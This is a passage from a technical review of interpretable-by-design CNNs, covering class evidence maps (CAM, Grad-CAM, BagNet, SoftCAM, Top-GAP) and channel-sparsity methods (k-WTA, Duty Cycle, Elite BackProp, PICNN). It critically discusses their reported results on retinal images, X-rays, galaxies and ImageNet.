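*Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization* (Zhou, Khosla and colleagues, 2015) introduced this rearrangement as a post-hoc method called class activation mapping (CAM), which applies the weights of a trained network's last layer to the feature maps before pooling. For any network that ends in average pooling and one linear layer, CAM gives the class evidence map exactly, apart from a constant factor. An off-the-shelf ResNet-50 therefore already has such a map, and rebuilding its last layers to output it explains nothing new. Training can add a penalty that makes the map sparse and a small receptive field that ties each cell to a small patch of the image.

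CAM doesn't apply directly to networks that end in several fully connected layers. Zhou and colleagues replaced those layers in VGG with a new convolution, average pooling and one linear layer, then retrained the network. The share of images whose correct class was missing from the network's top five guesses rose from 11.4% to 12.2%.

*Grad-CAM*, by Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), avoids the retraining. It measures how much the class score would change if each activation changed slightly, averages these gradients over each feature map, and uses the averages as weights:

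α_dc = average over (i, j) of ∂score_c / ∂F_d[i, j]

GradCAM_c = ReLU(Σ_d α_dc · F_d)

If the network ends in average pooling and one linear layer, the gradient is w_dc / N² at every position, so Grad-CAM's weights equal the CAM weights up to a constant factor, as Selvaraju and colleagues point out. Grad-CAM then differs only in its final ReLU, which removes all evidence against the class. In the example above, the ReLU would leave 8 and 2 in the left column and zeros in the right, with an average of 2.5 instead of the true score of 1. When more layers follow the feature maps, the weights are only a linear approximation of those layers, and the cells may not add up to the score even without the ReLU.

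*End-to-end Feature Alignment* (Farvardin and Chapman, 2026) presents FA-CNN, a network whose raw feature maps are Grad-CAM maps. Each class has its own group of R channels, and the class score is the average of that group over all channels and positions. The score's gradient is the same positive constant for every channel in the group and zero for all others. Grad-CAM's weighted sum therefore reduces to the average of the group's feature maps, and the ReLU changes nothing because those activations are never negative.

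The proof is correct, but it follows almost directly from the design and doesn't make the map more faithful than a Grad-CAM map of the same network. FA-CNN also cannot represent evidence against a class. In a test that removed up to 20% of the pixels, its maps did worse than those from perturbation methods, which cover parts of the image and record the effect. Farvardin and Chapman suspect that the lack of negative evidence explains this result. FA-CNN was 81.8% accurate on 100 classes of ImageNet, a large photograph collection, compared with 83.4% for a conventionally trained ResNet-18.

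### Small patches and an L1 penalty

The small receptive field comes from BagNet, a modified ResNet-50 that Brendel and Bethge (2019) introduced in *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*. Each position in its last feature map depends on a patch of only 33 × 33 pixels. BagNet replaces many of ResNet-50's 3 × 3 filters with 1 × 1 filters, which don't enlarge the receptive field, and shortens the strides, which also keeps the final map finer. The network adds up evidence from the patches regardless of their arrangement. On ImageNet, the correct class was still among its top five predictions for 87.6% of images.

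Djoumessi, Ilanchezian and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Activations for Interpretable Disease Grading*, found that BagNet's evidence was dense when they applied it to photographs of the retina. Positive and negative values covered the whole eye, including areas of no clinical interest. They therefore gave the network an explicit class evidence map and added an L1 penalty on it to the training loss:

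loss = cross-entropy + λ · Σ_ijc |A_c[i, j]|

Cross-entropy measures the classification error, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The network trained with this penalty is called the sparse BagNet, and the same network with λ = 0 is called the dense BagNet.

In the 2 × 2 example, the absolute values add up to 16. A map with 4 in one corner and zeros elsewhere would give the same score of 1 with a total of only 4, but so would a map with 1 in every cell. The penalty thus discourages evidence that cancels out, but for a given score it doesn't favour one strong patch over many weak ones. Any preference for a few strong patches has to come from the images. If only a few patches distinguish a diseased eye from a healthy one, evidence anywhere else adds just as much to the penalty and does less to reduce the error.

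The penalty also discourages confident predictions. With patches 8 pixels apart, a 512 × 512 image gives a map of about 60 × 60 positions. A score of 1 then requires absolute values that total at least 3,600. This adds at least 0.18 to the loss at λ = 0.00005, the value Djoumessi and colleagues used for their main task. They chose this value by hand as the strongest penalty that did not lower validation performance too much.

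### The sparse BagNet on retinal photographs

Diabetic retinopathy damages the small blood vessels of the retina and first appears as tiny lesions, such as bleeds and bulges in the vessel walls. A 33 × 33 pixel patch, about 0.4% of a 512 × 512 image, is large enough to contain one. Djoumessi and colleagues used 45,923 photographs from a public competition, after an automatic filter had removed poor-quality ones. Each photograph has a grade from 0 (no retinopathy) to 4 (most advanced). They used three quarters of the photographs for training, a tenth for validation and the rest for testing. The main task was to separate grades 2 to 4, which call for referral to a specialist, from grades 0 and 1.

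| | ResNet-50 | Dense BagNet | Sparse BagNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.942 | 0.936 | 0.928 |
| Sensitivity | 0.810 | 0.779 | 0.750 |
| Specificity | 0.993 | 0.991 | 1.0 |
| AUC | 0.960 | 0.957 | 0.937 |

Sensitivity is the share of diseased eyes the network detects, and specificity is the share of the others it correctly clears. AUC measures how well the scores rank diseased eyes above the rest, regardless of the cut-off. Accuracy fell by only 1.4 percentage points from ResNet-50 to the sparse BagNet, but missed cases rose from 19 to 25 in every 100 diseased eyes. About half of the increase came with the small patches and half with the penalty. Since the sparse BagNet produced almost no false alarms, a lower cut-off would recover some of the missed cases, though its lower AUC means it also ranks the images somewhat less well.

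The figures don't quite fit the task as described. Grades 2 to 4 make up about 12% of the photographs, so a specificity of 1.0 and a sensitivity of 0.750 would give an accuracy of 0.97. The reported accuracies imply that 26% to 29% of the test images were diseased, close to the 27% with retinopathy of any grade. The comparison between the networks probably still holds, but the table isn't a reliable way to estimate how many patients a clinic would miss.

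The penalty changed the maps much more than it changed the accuracy. In healthy eyes, the share of non-zero values that counted against disease rose from 0.922 to 0.991. In diseased eyes, the share that counted in favour of disease rose from 0.145 to 0.374, so most of the remaining values still counted against disease. Djoumessi and colleagues attribute this to the large areas of background without lesions.

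To test whether the positive evidence fell on lesions, an ophthalmologist marked every lesion she found on 15 test images. Of the patches with positive evidence, 21.9% contained a marked lesion for the dense BagNet and 79.1% for the sparse one. She then re-examined the sparse model's apparent false alarms and decided that almost all of them probably contained lesions she had missed. But she knew the model had picked those patches, so this second look is weaker evidence than her original marks.

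The difference is large, although the sample is only fifteen images. A fairer baseline would have been the dense map with its weak values hidden, which might also have had much higher precision. The hidden values would still affect the dense model's score, whereas the sparse map shows every value that affects the sparse model's score. The experiment therefore supports the penalty as a way to get a short and complete explanation, but it doesn't show that training with the penalty is necessary to find the lesions.

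*An inherently interpretable AI model improves screening speed and accuracy for early diabetic retinopathy* (Djoumessi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger test, this time on detecting retinopathy of any grade. The sparse BagNet had an accuracy of 0.906, compared with 0.914 for ResNet-50. Three ophthalmologists marked lesions on 65 images, and the software drew at most twelve boxes around the strongest evidence in each. The paper gives the share of boxes containing a lesion as 0.960 in the text but 0.941 in the results table. The share was 0.656 for boxes from Guided Backpropagation, a post-hoc method that traces a score back to individual pixels, applied to ResNet-50. The sparse BagNet was less precise on mild cases (0.783) than on moderate ones (0.970).

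Six ophthalmologists, three of them authors of the study, then graded photographs. Their accuracy was 0.611 unaided, 0.758 when they saw the model's prediction and 0.786 when they also saw the boxes. Most of the gain came from the prediction. The boxes made a clearer difference to speed, reducing the average time per image from 15.9 seconds with the prediction alone to 11.7 seconds.

### The severe cases that overall accuracy hides

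Djoumessi and colleagues also trained their 2023 networks to tell all five grades apart, with a much weaker penalty of λ = 0.000006. Overall accuracy was again similar, at 0.862 for ResNet-50, 0.864 for the dense BagNet and 0.850 for the sparse one. The two BagNets look less similar when compared by the share of images each graded correctly.

| True grade | Share of all images | Dense BagNet | Sparse BagNet |
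|---|---|---|---|
| 0, none | 73% | 0.97 | 0.98 |
| 1, mild | 15% | 0.34 | 0.29 |
| 2, moderate | 8% | 0.68 | 0.70 |
| 3, severe | 3% | 0.52 | 0.00 |
| 4, proliferative | 1% | 0.43 | 0.22 |

The sparse BagNet never recognised a severe case and missed 78% of the proliferative ones, grading most cases of both kinds as moderate. The dense model had recognised 52% of severe cases, but these are only 3% of the total, so missing them all lowers overall accuracy by only about 1.6 percentage points. Most of these errors would not change the decision to refer a patient, since moderate retinopathy also calls for referral, but they would change how urgent the referral is. Kappa, which measures agreement with the true grades beyond chance, fell more visibly, from 0.830 to 0.780.

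Djoumessi and colleagues suggest that the sparse BagNet was not designed for the larger lesions of grades 3 and 4. But patch size can't be the whole explanation, because the dense BagNet has the same 33-pixel patches and recognised half of the severe cases. The L1 penalty must also contribute, perhaps because a large lesion appears as weak evidence in many neighbouring patches, and the penalty tends to remove weak evidence first. This is a reason to check each class separately, especially the rare ones, before accepting a value of λ.

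### SoftCAM and its comparison with post-hoc maps

SoftCAM applies the same idea to standard networks without shrinking their receptive fields. Djoumessi and Berens (2025), in *Soft-CAM*, a paper revised in 2026, describe the conversion:

1. Remove the global average pooling before the classifier.
2. Replace each fully connected layer with a convolution that applies the same kind of weights at every position, using 1 × 1 filters.
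3. Average the resulting class evidence maps to get the class scores.
4. Train the network further on the new task, with a penalty on the maps if desired.

ResNet-50 ends in a single linear layer, so steps 1 to 3 leave its output unchanged. VGG-16 ends in several fully connected layers with ReLUs between them. Applying a ReLU before averaging gives a different result from applying it after, so the converted VGG-16 is a new network that needs training before use.

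The penalty is an ElasticNet, which adds λ₁ times an L1 term and λ₂ times an L2 term. The L1 term pushes weak evidence to exactly zero. The L2 term shrinks large values most and leaves small ones in place, which suits findings that cover a large area. The reported experiments use one term at a time, so they don't show how the two perform together.

Djoumessi and Berens tested SoftCAM on retinal photographs, on cross-sectional scans of the retina (optical coherence tomography, or OCT) and on chest X-rays of patients with and without pneumonia. The converted networks were nearly as accurate as the originals. For ResNet-50, the ordinary and sparse versions reached 0.899 and 0.895 on photographs, 0.994 and 0.996 on OCT scans, and 0.953 and 0.941 on X-rays.

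The post-hoc methods were used to explain the ordinary networks. Besides Grad-CAM, they included ScoreCAM and LayerCAM, which weight the feature maps differently, and two methods that work on single pixels, Guided Backpropagation and Integrated Gradients. The first measure, precision, divides the image into 33 × 33 patches and counts how many of the 15 highest-scoring ones overlap a finding that doctors have marked. The second, the deletion score, measures how much of the network's confidence remains on average as the patches are covered one by one, starting with the highest-scoring. A lower deletion score suggests a more faithful map. The results for ResNet-50 follow, with precision before the slash and deletion after it.

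| | Photographs | OCT | X-rays |
|---|---|---|---|
| ScoreCAM | 0.22 / 0.77 | 0.12 / 0.84 | 0.72 / 0.98 |
| LayerCAM | 0.25 / 0.76 | 0.11 / 0.85 | 0.75 / 0.97 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.37 / 0.75 | 0.15 / 0.84 | 0.75 / 0.97 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.38 / 0.69 | 0.36 / 0.80 | 0.60 / 0.98 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.34 / 0.73 | 0.30 / 0.82 | 0.56 / 0.98 |
| SoftCAM, no penalty | 0.40 / 0.79 | 0.46 / 0.84 | 0.74 / 0.95 |
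| SoftCAM, L1 penalty | 0.52 / 0.78 | 0.86 / 0.57 | 0.78 / 0.95 |

Sparse SoftCAM had the highest precision on all three datasets and by far the best deletion score on OCT scans. On retinal photographs, however, the two SoftCAM versions had the worst deletion scores of all seven methods, so the map that agreed best with the doctors' marks was not the most faithful by this measure. Covering the patches that SoftCAM ranked highest reduced its network's confidence less than covering Guided Backpropagation's highest-ranked patches reduced the ordinary network's confidence. With VGG-16, sparse SoftCAM's advantage in precision was less consistent. Grad-CAM matched it on photographs (both 0.65) and was slightly higher on X-rays (0.72 versus 0.71).

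SoftCAM and the post-hoc methods explain separately trained networks, so a difference in deletion scores may reflect how easily each network loses confidence as well as the quality of the maps. The number of patches scored also seems to vary between methods. When Djoumessi and Berens counted 30 patches instead of 15, sparse SoftCAM's precision on photographs and OCT scans stayed the same, although adding lower-ranked patches should normally reduce it. Its maps probably had fewer than 15 patches with positive evidence, and the measure seems to have covered only those. High precision would then be easier to reach for a method that marks three patches than for one that marks fifteen.

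Without a penalty, ordinary and converted ResNet-50s compute the same kind of map, so Grad-CAM and SoftCAM should score about the same. They did on X-rays when Djoumessi and Berens measured the share of positive evidence that fell inside the doctors' boxes, which was 0.525 for Grad-CAM and 0.526 for SoftCAM. On OCT scans, though, patch precision was 0.15 for Grad-CAM and 0.46 for SoftCAM. The conversion itself can't account for this gap. It may come from differences between training runs, or from Grad-CAM's ReLU, which removes negative values and so can make a patch with more negative than positive evidence look positive. The effect of the penalty is therefore easiest to judge by comparing SoftCAM with and without it. With the penalty, precision rose from 0.40 to 0.52 on photographs and from 0.46 to 0.86 on OCT scans.

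Sparsity was less suitable for pneumonia, which can fill much of a lung. With ResNet-50, the L1 penalty raised the share of evidence inside the doctors' boxes from 0.526 to 0.654, but a measure of how fully the evidence covered those boxes fell from 0.251 to 0.182. The L2 penalty lowered the share to 0.440 and raised coverage to 0.316. ScoreCAM on the ordinary network did about as well as the L2 version, at 0.470 and 0.318.

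### Why a cell may depend on distant pixels

Applying the class weights before averaging guarantees that each cell contributes its value, divided by the number of cells, to the class score, but it doesn't establish which pixels produced that value. For a 512 × 512 image, SoftCAM's map has 16 × 16 cells. When the software enlarges the map and lays it over the image, each cell covers roughly 32 × 32 pixels, and a viewer will naturally assume that the evidence lies within them.

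But ResNet-50's receptive field of 483 pixels lets a cell near the centre depend on almost the whole image. VGG-16's is 212 pixels, by the formula from the first section. A lesion near the edge of the retina could raise the evidence in a cell several steps away, and the loss doesn't penalize this. As in Sparling, sparsity can't replace a small receptive field, because a network could gather weak signals from a wide area into one strong cell. Influence is usually strongest near the centre of a receptive field, so the error may often be small, but the map doesn't show whether it is.

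In BagNet, a cell cannot depend on anything outside its 33 × 33 patch, so a doctor can cut out the patch and know that it contains everything that determined the cell's value. To find out whether a SoftCAM cell depends on pixels outside the area it covers, one would have to change those pixels and check whether the cell's value changes. Djoumessi and Berens name SoftCAM's large receptive fields and coarse maps as limitations.

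The sparse BagNet's boxes contained lesions 94% to 96% of the time, while sparse SoftCAM with ResNet-50 had a precision of 0.52 on the same 65 annotated photographs. The two studies' measures differ too much for a direct comparison, so it is unclear how much precision the small patches add. Guided Backpropagation on a ResNet-50, for example, scored 0.656 in the BagNet study and only 0.38 in the SoftCAM study.

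### Limiting the number of positions with Top-GAP

An L1 penalty controls how many positions stay active only indirectly. Top-GAP, from Nieradzik, Stephani and Keuper (2024), *Top-GAP*, sets a limit by averaging only the k largest values in each class's map:

score_c = (1/k) · (sum of the k largest values of A_c)

With k = 1, Top-GAP is max pooling, and with k equal to the number of positions it is average pooling. An L1 penalty on the map pushes values outside the top k towards zero. Under ordinary averaging, evidence spread over many cells incurs no larger penalty than evidence in one cell, but under Top-GAP a value outside the top k adds to the penalty without affecting the score. The network also combines feature maps from several layers into a finer map, for example 56 × 56 instead of 7 × 7, because each cell of the last layer covers too large an area. The deeper layers still feed into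 that map, so each of its cells can depend on distant pixels.

Accuracy hardly changed in most tests. On ImageNet, for example, ResNet-18 went from 0.698 to 0.697. Nieradzik and colleagues measured how well the maps fit the objects by dividing the area shared by map and object by the total area the two cover. On bird photographs, this ratio rose from 0.268 with Grad-CAM on the ordinary ResNet-18 to 0.435 with Top-GAP, and on everyday objects it rose from 0.371 to 0.391. Some of that gain may come from the finer map rather than the limit on positions. Nieradzik and colleagues also tried several values of k and reported the best result, which favours their method.

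Their comparison with an L1 penalty alone better isolates the effect of the limit. On the bird photographs, making the penalty ten times stronger lowered ResNet-18's accuracy from 0.69 to 0.63, while the average size of the values in the map fell only from 0.152 to 0.141. With Top-GAP and the stronger penalty, k = 1,024 gave an accuracy of 0.69 and an average of 0.174, and k = 128 gave 0.66 and 0.057. The limit thus allowed much sparser maps with a smaller loss of accuracy. But the same k applies to every image, which works better for microscope slides, where objects have similar sizes, than for photographs, where a bird may fill the frame or only a corner of it.

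## Making few channels respond to each image or class

A class evidence map shows where a network found support for a class, but each cell adds up the contributions of hundreds of channels, so a reader can see that a patch counted but not which pattern in it mattered. Some designs in this section let only the strongest few channels respond to an image, and others tie each class to a small group of channels.

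### Keeping only the k largest values

The simplest rule keeps the k largest values in a list and sets the rest to zero:

φ_k(y)_j = y_j if y_j is among the k largest entries of y, and 0 otherwise

The k-winners-take-all (k-WTA) rule keeps the k largest values in a layer and sets the rest to zero. If several values tie for the last place, the ones that come first in the list are kept. Versions that output only zeros and ones go back to the 1980s. *Enhancing Adversarial Defense by k-Winners-Take-All* (Xiao, Zhong and Zheng, 2019) replaces the ReLU in modern networks with k-WTA to make them harder to fool with tiny deliberate changes to an image. Because layers differ in size, Xiao and colleagues fix a fraction γ and set k to γ · N, rounded down, for a layer with N values.

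Suppose five channels have the values 3.0, 2.6, 2.0, 1.0 and 0.2 at one position. With k = 2, the layer keeps the two largest and outputs 3.0, 2.6, 0, 0, 0, whereas a ReLU would have kept all five. The designer therefore sets the density exactly, with no penalty to tune. But because every image gets the same number of active values, a blank image still gets k, some of which mean nothing, and a crowded image gets no more than k. Sparling avoids this because its thresholds fix the density only on average.

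How much k-WTA helps someone interpret a layer depends on which values compete. Xiao and colleagues flatten a layer's whole tensor so that all its values compete together, because this gave the best protection against attacks. At γ = 0.2, the last convolutional layer of VGG-16 would keep about 20,000 of its 100,000 values, enough for all 512 channels to be active at 39 positions each. This version of k-WTA therefore limits the number of active values but not the number of active channels. To limit the channels, one has to apply k-WTA across channels at each position, or after pooling has reduced each channel to a single number.

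The rule is also abrupt. If the third channel in the example rises from 2.0 to just above 2.6, it enters the output at full strength and the second channel drops to zero. Xiao and colleagues want such jumps because an attacker can't follow a gradient across them, and they find that the jumps grow as γ shrinks. But the jumps make interpretation harder, since two nearly identical images can have different active channels and so different explanations. A Sparling layer subtracts its threshold, so a channel just above the threshold has an output close to zero.

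Training converged slowly at ratios of 0.2 or less, so Xiao and colleagues started at a higher ratio and lowered it in small steps, with two epochs (passes through the training data) at each step. Gupta and colleagues later needed a similar schedule for far lower densities.

### Channels that never win

The gradient of the k-WTA layer is 1 for a winner and 0 for every other value. In the example, training on the image therefore adjusts the filters of the first two channels but not those of the other three. A channel that starts slightly ahead can win more often, improve, and then win even more often, while a channel that never wins anywhere never changes and is called dead. Ahmad and Scheinkman (2019), in *How Can We Be So Dense?*, describe how a few units can dominate a layer like this and counter it with a method that Kasioumis and colleagues call Duty Cycle.

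A unit's duty cycle d is a running average of how often it has been among the winners. For k winners out of n units, the target is a = k/n. Each unit gets a boost factor

b = exp(β · (a − d))

which is above 1 for units that have won too seldom and below 1 for those that have won too often. The layer then works in four steps:

1. Multiply each value by its unit's boost factor.
2. Find the k largest products.
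3. Output the original, unboosted values of those k units and zero for the rest.
4. Update the duty cycles.

In the five-channel example, the target is 2/5 = 0.4. With β = 1 and a history in which the first two channels usually won, the layer computes the following.

| Channel | Value | Duty cycle | Boost | Boosted value | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.0 | 0.9 | 0.61 | 1.82 | 0 |
| 2 | 2.6 | 0.7 | 0.74 | 1.93 | 2.6 |
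| 3 | 2.0 | 0.3 | 1.11 | 2.21 | 2.0 |
| 4 | 1.0 | 0.1 | 1.35 | 1.35 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 1.49 | 0.30 | 0 |

Channel 3 now wins and learns from the image. Channel 1 loses even though it matched the image best, so a zero in a boosted layer doesn't always mean the pattern is absent.

Boosting can't make every channel win. The boost factor for a unit that never wins is e^β times the factor for one that always wins. This ratio is 2.7 for β = 1 and 4.5 for β = 1.5, the two values Ahmad and Scheinkman used. Channel 5 would need a larger ratio. If a unit's value is negative, multiplying it by a factor above 1 moves the unit further down the ranking.

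In convolutional layers, Ahmad and Scheinkman keep one duty cycle per filter, since a filter has the same weights at every position. They trained small networks on handwritten digits and on one-second recordings of spoken words. With two convolutional layers, digit accuracy was 99.31% for the dense network and 99.09% for the sparse one. On the spoken words, accuracy was 96.37% for the dense network and 96.65% for the sparse one, whose sparse layers kept only between 9.5% and 12.5% of their values active. After training, they raised k by 50% because this slightly improved accuracy, so anyone inspecting a sparse layer would see 50% more active values than it had during training.

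They wanted networks that resist noise, and sparsity clearly helped. Across eleven noise levels, the sparse digit-recognition network gave 103,764 correct answers, compared with 97,040 for the dense one. They did not examine what individual units learned to detect. Boosting pushes all units to be active equally often, so it has the same difficulty with rare patterns as Sparling's equal densities.

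### Four features per galaxy

Sparse Feature Networks apply the top-k rule to whole channels. Wu (2025), in *Insights on Galaxy Evolution from Interpretable Sparse Feature Networks*, inserts the rule into a ResNet-18 between the average pooling and the last linear layer. Pooling reduces each of the 512 channels to one number, the rule keeps the four largest numbers, and the prediction is a weighted sum of those four.

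Wu trained one such network to estimate a galaxy's metallicity, the amount of oxygen relative to hydrogen in its gas, from a colour image of 144 × 144 pixels. The data covered 117,223 galaxies, with a fifth held back for validation. Metallicity varies by 0.207 dex across them (a dex is a factor of ten), and the network's typical error was 0.086 dex. An ordinary convolutional network in earlier work had reached an error of 0.085 dex. Using only the two most frequent features raised the new network's error to 0.087 dex.

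Those two features are easy to describe. One responds to red, face-on galaxies with a bright core and raises the estimate. The other responds to blue, edge-on discs and lowers it. A galaxy's tilt should not affect its chemistry, but it does affect the measurements the network learned from, because the telescope's fibres pick up more light from the metal-poor outskirts when a disc is edge-on. The readable feature exposes this bias in the data, which a low error alone would not have revealed.

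The layer is sparse for each image but not over the dataset, since the first feature is active for 99.6% of galaxies and the second for 87.9%. A person therefore learns almost nothing from knowing that these two features fired, and has to look at how strongly they fired instead. Most of the 512 channels hardly matter. In a second network, which predicts the brightness of four spectral lines, the eight most frequently active features account for 99.99% of the variance. Wu uses no boosting, and dead channels seem to do no harm here because the astronomer wants a short list of features.

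Wu also tested whether an ordinary network could be summarized in a similar way after training, by fitting a linear model to the first few principal components of a layer's values (the directions along which they vary most). For metallicity, two components gave an error of 0.175 dex, compared with 0.086 dex for the sparse network with k = 2. For the spectral lines, eight components did about as well as the sparse network with k = 8 (0.2396 and 0.2389).

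The metallicity result is weaker evidence against post-hoc analysis than it looks, because it tests only principal components. A standard ResNet-18 ends in a linear layer, so one weighted sum of its 512 features gives its prediction exactly. Principal component analysis misses this sum because it chooses combinations of features by their variance, without using the target. A post-hoc method that uses the target could do much better.

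The design does not tie a feature to a location in the image. The top-k step comes after pooling, and by the formula in the first section, a ResNet-18 has a receptive field of 435 pixels, three times the width of these images. Wu suggests using a smaller receptive field.

### Strengthening the winners without removing the rest

ExplaiNet leaves every channel active and changes only their relative strength. Kaplanoglou and Diamantaras (2024), in *Learning local discrete features in explainable-by-design convolutional neural networks*, borrow the idea of lateral inhibition from neuroscience, where a strongly responding neuron suppresses its neighbours. At each position, their layer computes

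z = a · (1 + softmax(a))

where a is the list of channel values and softmax turns the list into positive shares that add up to 1. For 3.0, 2.6, 2.0, 1.0 and 0.2, the shares are 0.45, 0.30, 0.16, 0.06 and 0.03, and the output is 4.34, 3.38, 2.33, 1.06 and 0.21. The strongest channel gains 45% and the weakest 3%. No positive value shrinks, let alone reaches zero, so the inhibition is only relative. The stronger channels also get larger gradients, and Kaplanoglou and Diamantaras prove that this makes the winner's weights change faster than those of its rivals.

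For each position, the method produces a readable ranking by recording which channels were strongest, in order, and discarding their values. With 16 channels, there are 43,680 possible rankings of the top four, but a trained network produces only a small fraction of them. An algorithm that biologists use to find recurring patterns in DNA then groups these rankings into at most 96 "motifs" per level of the network. Finally, a simple probabilistic classifier predicts the network's answer from the motifs in the image.

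On handwritten digits, this classifier matched the network's answer for 9.8% of images using the first level's motifs, 53.0% using the fifth level's and 99.6% using the eighth and last level's. Guessing would match it about 10% of the time, so the early motifs don't explain the decision on their own. The late motifs predict it well, but the network itself still uses all of its values, and the motifs come from a second model that imitates its output, which is the kind of explanation Rudin criticises.

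Accuracy did not fall. On CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 small photographs of objects and animals in ten classes, a 20-layer ResNet went from 91.59% to 91.88% and a 40-layer DenseNet from 93.41% to 93.80%. These differences are about as large as the uncertainty between training runs, and the ExplaiNets used a different strength of weight regularization. Kaplanoglou and Diamantaras tested only tiny images with few classes. The channels of an ordinary trained network could also be ranked, so the special layer adds only a clearer separation between the first- and second-ranked channels.

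### A small elite for each class

All the methods so far choose winners image by image, and nothing stops two photographs of the same class from having different ones. Elite BackProp, from Kasioumis and colleagues, adds a penalty to the training loss so that each class comes to rely on a fixed group of filters. It needs no labels beyond the class of each image. For one layer, it works as follows:

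1. For each image i, average the absolute activations of each filter j over all positions. Call the result A_ij.
2. Add A_ij to a running total D_jc, where c is the image's class.
3. For each class, rank the filters by their totals. The top K are the elite of that class.
4. Charge nothing for the activations of elite filters. Charge every other filter A_ij · D_jc / D_Kc, where D_Kc is the total of the filter in K-th place.
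5. Add up the charges over the batch, multiply by λ, and add the result to the classification loss.

If K = 2 and five filters have totals of 900, 600, 540, 60 and 0 for the class "street", the first two form the elite. On a street image, the penalty weight per unit of activation is 0.9 for the third filter, 0.1 for the fourth and 0 for the fifth. The penalty is heaviest for the filter just below the elite, which opens a gap between the elite and the rest. A filter that seldom responds to streets has a low weight, so an occasional strong response from it adds little to the penalty. Kasioumis and colleagues call one minus this weight the filter's probability of being active for the class. The name is confusing because their formula gives a probability of 1 to a filter that never fires on the class.

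Two classes may share elite filters. For example, if trees appear beside both forest roads and highways, one tree filter can serve both classes. Kasioumis and colleagues show a filter that responded to trees, road surface and cyclists before the extra training but only to trees afterwards. Another filter went from responding to traffic signs and trees to responding only to signs. These examples are hand-picked, but they show what the method is meant to do.

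The penalty does not apply to elite filters, whatever patterns they respond to, so a filter in the elite for dogs may fire at noses in one photograph and tails in another. Averaging over positions also favours filters for large, spread-out patterns such as foliage, because a small sign that strongly activates two cells adds little to the total. The totals never decay during training, so a filter that ranks high early on avoids the penalty and tends to keep its high rank, much as early winners do under k-WTA. This is less of a risk when training starts from a network that already has useful filters, as it did here.

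The penalty does not alter the forward pass, so nothing guarantees that only K filters will respond to a new image after training. The next layer could also undo the penalty's effect during training by using larger weights on smaller activations. Kasioumis and colleagues recommend regularizing those weights, although they did not do so in their main comparison and saw no significant difference in preliminary tests.

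### How Elite BackProp compared with its rivals

Kasioumis and colleagues tested the method at the last convolutional layer of a VGG-16 pretrained on ImageNet. They used two tasks, both small for a layer of 512 channels. One had 14,998 road scenes in three classes (forest road, highway and street), and the other had 5,334 photographs of six kinds of animal from the Pascal collection.

They compared it with k-WTA, Duty Cycle, an expected-activation penalty and Sparseout. The expected-activation penalty pulls each unit's average activation towards a low fixed level. Sparseout (Khan and Stavness, 2019) adds noise during training. For each activation a, it randomly either subtracts |a|^(q/2) or adds |a|^(q/2) · (1 − p)/p, where p is the probability of adding. When q = 2 and a is not negative, the result is either 0 or a/p, which is the same as Dropout, the common technique of switching off random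 units during training. When q is below 2, the noise is disproportionately large for small activations, which encourages the network to do without them. When q is above 2, activations become denser.

Kasioumis and colleagues measured how short an explanation of each network could be by marking every filter as on or off for each image and training a decision tree to predict the network's output from these marks. Each path through the tree is a rule, such as "if filters A and C are on and B is off, the image is a highway". Each table cell gives the value for road scenes first and Pascal animals second. Fidelity is the share of images on which the tree's prediction matches the network's.

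| | Hoyer measure | Filters used in rules | Fidelity (%) | Network accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 0.56 / 0.45 | 44 / 54 | 82.4 / 57.7 | 87.5 / 86.5 |
| Sparseout | 0.63 / 0.49 | 36 / 39 | 84.8 / 68.3 | 89.0 / 92.2 |
| k-WTA | 0.64 / 0.48 | 31 / 48 | 86.5 / 71.2 | 89.3 / 91.9 |
| Duty Cycle | 0.74 / 0.62 | 28 / 44 | 87.1 / 67.3 | 89.2 / 87.5 |
| Expected activation | 0.93 / 0.73 | 19 / 42 | 84.4 / 59.3 | 88.9 / 87.9 |
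| Elite BackProp | 0.93 / 0.86 | 12 / 26 | 89.9 / 72.7 | 89.5 / 89.2 |

On the road scenes, a tree can describe the Elite BackProp network with 12 filters instead of 44, and it agrees with the network more often. A rival method, the expected-activation penalty, made the layer just as sparse by the Hoyer measure, yet its tree needed 19 filters and had lower fidelity. Sparsity alone therefore doesn't explain the short rules, and arranging the active filters by class probably contributes.

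The comparison with the other three methods is less fair and shows little about how they perform at high sparsity, because Kasioumis and colleagues chose each method's settings by validation accuracy and used sparsity only to break near-ties. On the road scenes, they used k-WTA with 80% of values kept, which removes little more than a ReLU might, and Duty Cycle with a target of 70%. For Sparseout, they used q = 2.5 on the road scenes, which makes activations denser, and q = 2 on the animals, which is ordinary Dropout.

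Kasioumis and colleagues claim that their method makes a network sparse with no loss of accuracy. Accuracy was higher than the unconstrained network's by 2.0 percentage points on the roads and 2.7 on the animals. But every other method in the table also beat the unconstrained network, including those that barely changed its sparsity. The networks with a sparsity method had 100 epochs of training on all layers after an initial stage that trained only the last layer. Kasioumis and colleagues do not say whether the unconstrained network also had those 100 epochs. If it didn't, the extra training could account for the whole gain.

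On the animals, Elite BackProp was 2.7 points less accurate than k-WTA and 3.0 points (about 42 of the 1,399 test photographs) less accurate than Sparseout. Both of those networks were much less sparse. Strong class-wise sparsity seems to have lowered accuracy by about three points on six kinds of animal, relative to the best network that Kasioumis and colleagues trained, and by no measurable amount on three easy classes of scenery.

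Khan and Stavness also found that image classifiers did better with denser activations. On CIFAR-10, a wide ResNet's error fell from 7.58% with q = 1.5 to 4.72% with q = 2 and 3.63% with q = 2.5. Language models did better with sparser activations, and q = 1.75 gave the best predictions.

The tree of extracted rules gives a different answer from the Elite BackProp network on one road scene in ten and on more than a quarter of the animal images. In those cases, its rules can't be the true reason for the network's answer. The tree also uses only which filters are on, while the network uses how strongly each filter responds and where. Fewer filters make the rules shorter, but nobody tested whether people could name what the 12 filters detect.

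### Channels reserved for a single class

Elite BackProp allows classes to share filters, whereas *PICNN* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2024) tries to give each class its own cluster. Alongside the network's weights, it learns a table of probabilities, one for each class and channel. In training, the network first classifies the image using all channels. It then draws a class from that prediction, keeps each channel with its probability for that class, sets the others to zero, and classifies the image again with the same final layers. Both predictions count in the loss, so the network has to learn clusters that can identify their class without the other channels.

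Selecting channels by the predicted class keeps the true label from leaking to the network. In an early version that selected them by the true label, the network soon learned to infer the label from which channels remained, without using their values.

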